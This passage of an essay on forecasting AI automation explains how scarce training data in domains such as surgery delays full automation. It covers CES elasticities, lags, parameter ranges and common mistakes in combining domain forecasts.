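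Cunningham and colleagues mention another reason to expect data to delay automation less. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms get more out of each example. In the running example, 0.4 of the 1 OOM a year comes from algorithms. If those algorithms stretched the data by the same factor, the data in the CES formula would grow by 0.9 OOMs a year in office administration and 0.65 in surgery. Even at ε = 0, full automation would then take 4.4 years instead of 8 in office administration, and 6.2 instead of 16 in surgery. This assumption changes the surgery date more than moving ε from 0 to 0.77 does. It is plausible for text, where a better algorithm can extract more from the same page, but less so for surgical complications missing from the recordings.

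The last row of the table is for objections like those in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. The review argues that recorded expert-level data is lacking, that such knowledge may be hard to ever record or convey, and that some kinds of ground truth are very expensive to create. It predicts that researchers will eventually solve these problems, but not with today's methods. If that is right about a domain, neither a lag nor a growth rate describes it, because nobody can start the work yet. A ten-year lag would be a made-up number, and it is more honest to give a probability that the breakthrough arrives by some year and start the lag from the breakthrough.

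One forecast can combine several treatments. In the three-domain example, suppose the forecaster ignores data for software, uses ε = 0.77 for office administration and surgery, and adds a year for surgery to follow the last patients. The dates are then 4, 6.3 and 13. The follow-up year counts in full only if developers have no earlier sign of success to train on. The forecaster also has to check that the thresholds don't already allow for the same scarcity.

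### Putting ranges on the inputs

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes compute-centric models as extremely sensitive to their parameters. It notes that modest changes in assumptions about biological efficiency can move a forecast by decades, and that the output of Davidson's model depends mostly on uncertain parameters for the automation of research. Including data in these models adds more uncertain parameters, which makes a single date even less informative.

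A lag needs separate ranges for its length and its start date. Suppose compute is sufficient in year 4, and surgeons think the data project would take two to five years and could start any time between today and year 4. The earliest automation date is then year 4, because the data project could finish before compute is sufficient, and the latest is year 9. Adding only the range of lengths to the compute date would give years 6 to 9.

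For ε, the experiments on text and images support a range of 0.5 to 0.9. Over that range, surgery is automated between year 8.1 and year 14.8 with equal weights, and between year 4.2 and year 10.8 with a 5% weight on data. At the central value of 0.77, the date is year 12.0 with equal weights and year 4.6 with the 5% weight. One of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish is the split of their research spending between people, data and the different uses of compute. Even one year of these figures would give a better estimate of the weight than outsiders can make now, except in domains such as surgery, where there is little data to buy.

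Full automation is reached only when the last domain is finished, so the ranges can't be combined by averaging. If ten domains each have a one-in-ten chance of finishing more than five years late, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one finishes that late is 65%. If the ten dates also have the same distribution, the median date of full automation is the date by which each domain has a 93% chance of being finished. A forecaster who enters the median date for every domain and takes the latest will get a date that is too early, probably by a lot.

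Delays are rarely independent, though. A strict privacy law would hold up hospitals, schools and courts together, and if compute replaced data poorly in one kind of office work, it would probably do so in others. If all ten domains shared one cause of delay, the 65% would fall back to 10%. A practical way to handle this is to run the model many times, drawing shared causes once per run and domain-specific causes separately for each domain.

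### What to report

The most useful comparison is between the full-automation dates that the same model gives with data ignored and with data included, keeping the other settings unchanged. The difference shows how much data moves the date. If a forecast gives only the date with data included, readers can't tell whether its author expects slow progress in chips or slow data collection in places like hospitals.

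The forecaster should next name the last domain to be automated, explain why it is last, and give the lag that the CES formula implies for it. The forecaster should then list the inputs: the length and start of each lag, the value of ε, the weight on data, how D was measured, and how fast D grows.

Dates for partial automation belong in the report too. In the three-domain example at ε = 0, AI can do half of all work tasks in year 2.6, 90% in year 10 and all of them in year 16. A government planning for unemployment would care about the first two dates and could be badly misled by the third.

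Some simulation runs never reach full automation, because ε is below 1 and the data in some domain has stopped growing. The forecaster should count these runs as later than any date and report their share. Dropping them because they have no date to average biases the forecast towards early dates. If 30% of runs never finish, the median over all runs is the date by which about 71% of the finishing runs have finished, rather than 50%.

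Epoch AI considers its model better suited to showing the general pattern of automation than to giving exact figures. It advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks strange, because the program that solves the model sometimes fails. The same test is useful when someone adds data to a model by hand. If moving ε from 0.77 to 0.75 shifts full automation by five years, readers need to know whether the program failed or the forecast is close to a ceiling.

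### Mistakes that appear when domains are combined

The two elasticities are easy to mix up because both go into a CES formula. The data-compute elasticity ε determines when AI becomes able to do the surgical work. The cross-task elasticity σ determines how much the economy gains while people are still doing that work, but doesn't affect the date when AI can take it over. Suppose AI has made the output of software and office administration unlimited, and all workers have moved to surgery. Total output can then be at most nine times its original level if σ = 0.5, but has no limit if σ = 2.

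Entering σ in place of ε gives a date that looks reasonable. Davidson's σ for research, about 0.67, would put surgery in year 13.6 if used as ε. The value of 5 that separates full from partial automation in one version of Farboodi and colleagues' model would put it in year 4.4. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates for compute and research staff, 2.58 and about zero. Used as ε, they would put surgery in years 4.5 and 16, but neither date would be based on evidence about data. Papers also differ in whether they report the elasticity or the exponent ρ. Davidson's exponent of −0.5 corresponds to the elasticity of 0.67.

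Averaging the domains before applying the formula hides the slowest one. Data in the three domains grows by 0.58 OOMs a year on average, which at ε = 0 gives full automation in year 6.9 instead of year 16. Adding up the lags makes the date too late when the projects run side by side. With lags of one year for office administration and three for surgery, full automation comes in year 7. It would come in year 8 only if the surgery project had to wait for the office data.

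Some forecasters report how long takeoff lasts, from 20% to 100% of tasks automated, instead of when it ends. In the three-domain example, takeoff starts today regardless of data delays, so a longer takeoff always means a later end. In Davidson's model, a longer takeoff can go with an earlier end. When he holds the difficulty of full automation fixed, a takeoff two years shorter goes with full automation three years later. Transferring a data delay from one kind of model to the other as "three more years of takeoff" may therefore move the full-automation date in the wrong direction.

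Data also can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. If hospitals record one operation in 100 today and recordings grow by 0.25 OOMs a year, they will be recording every operation by year 8. After that, each year adds the same number of recordings as the year before. At ε = 1 this changes nothing, because surgery is automated in year 6.4, before the limit is reached. At ε = 0.77 the date moves from year 12 to about year 23, and at ε = 0 it moves from year 16 to about year 180.
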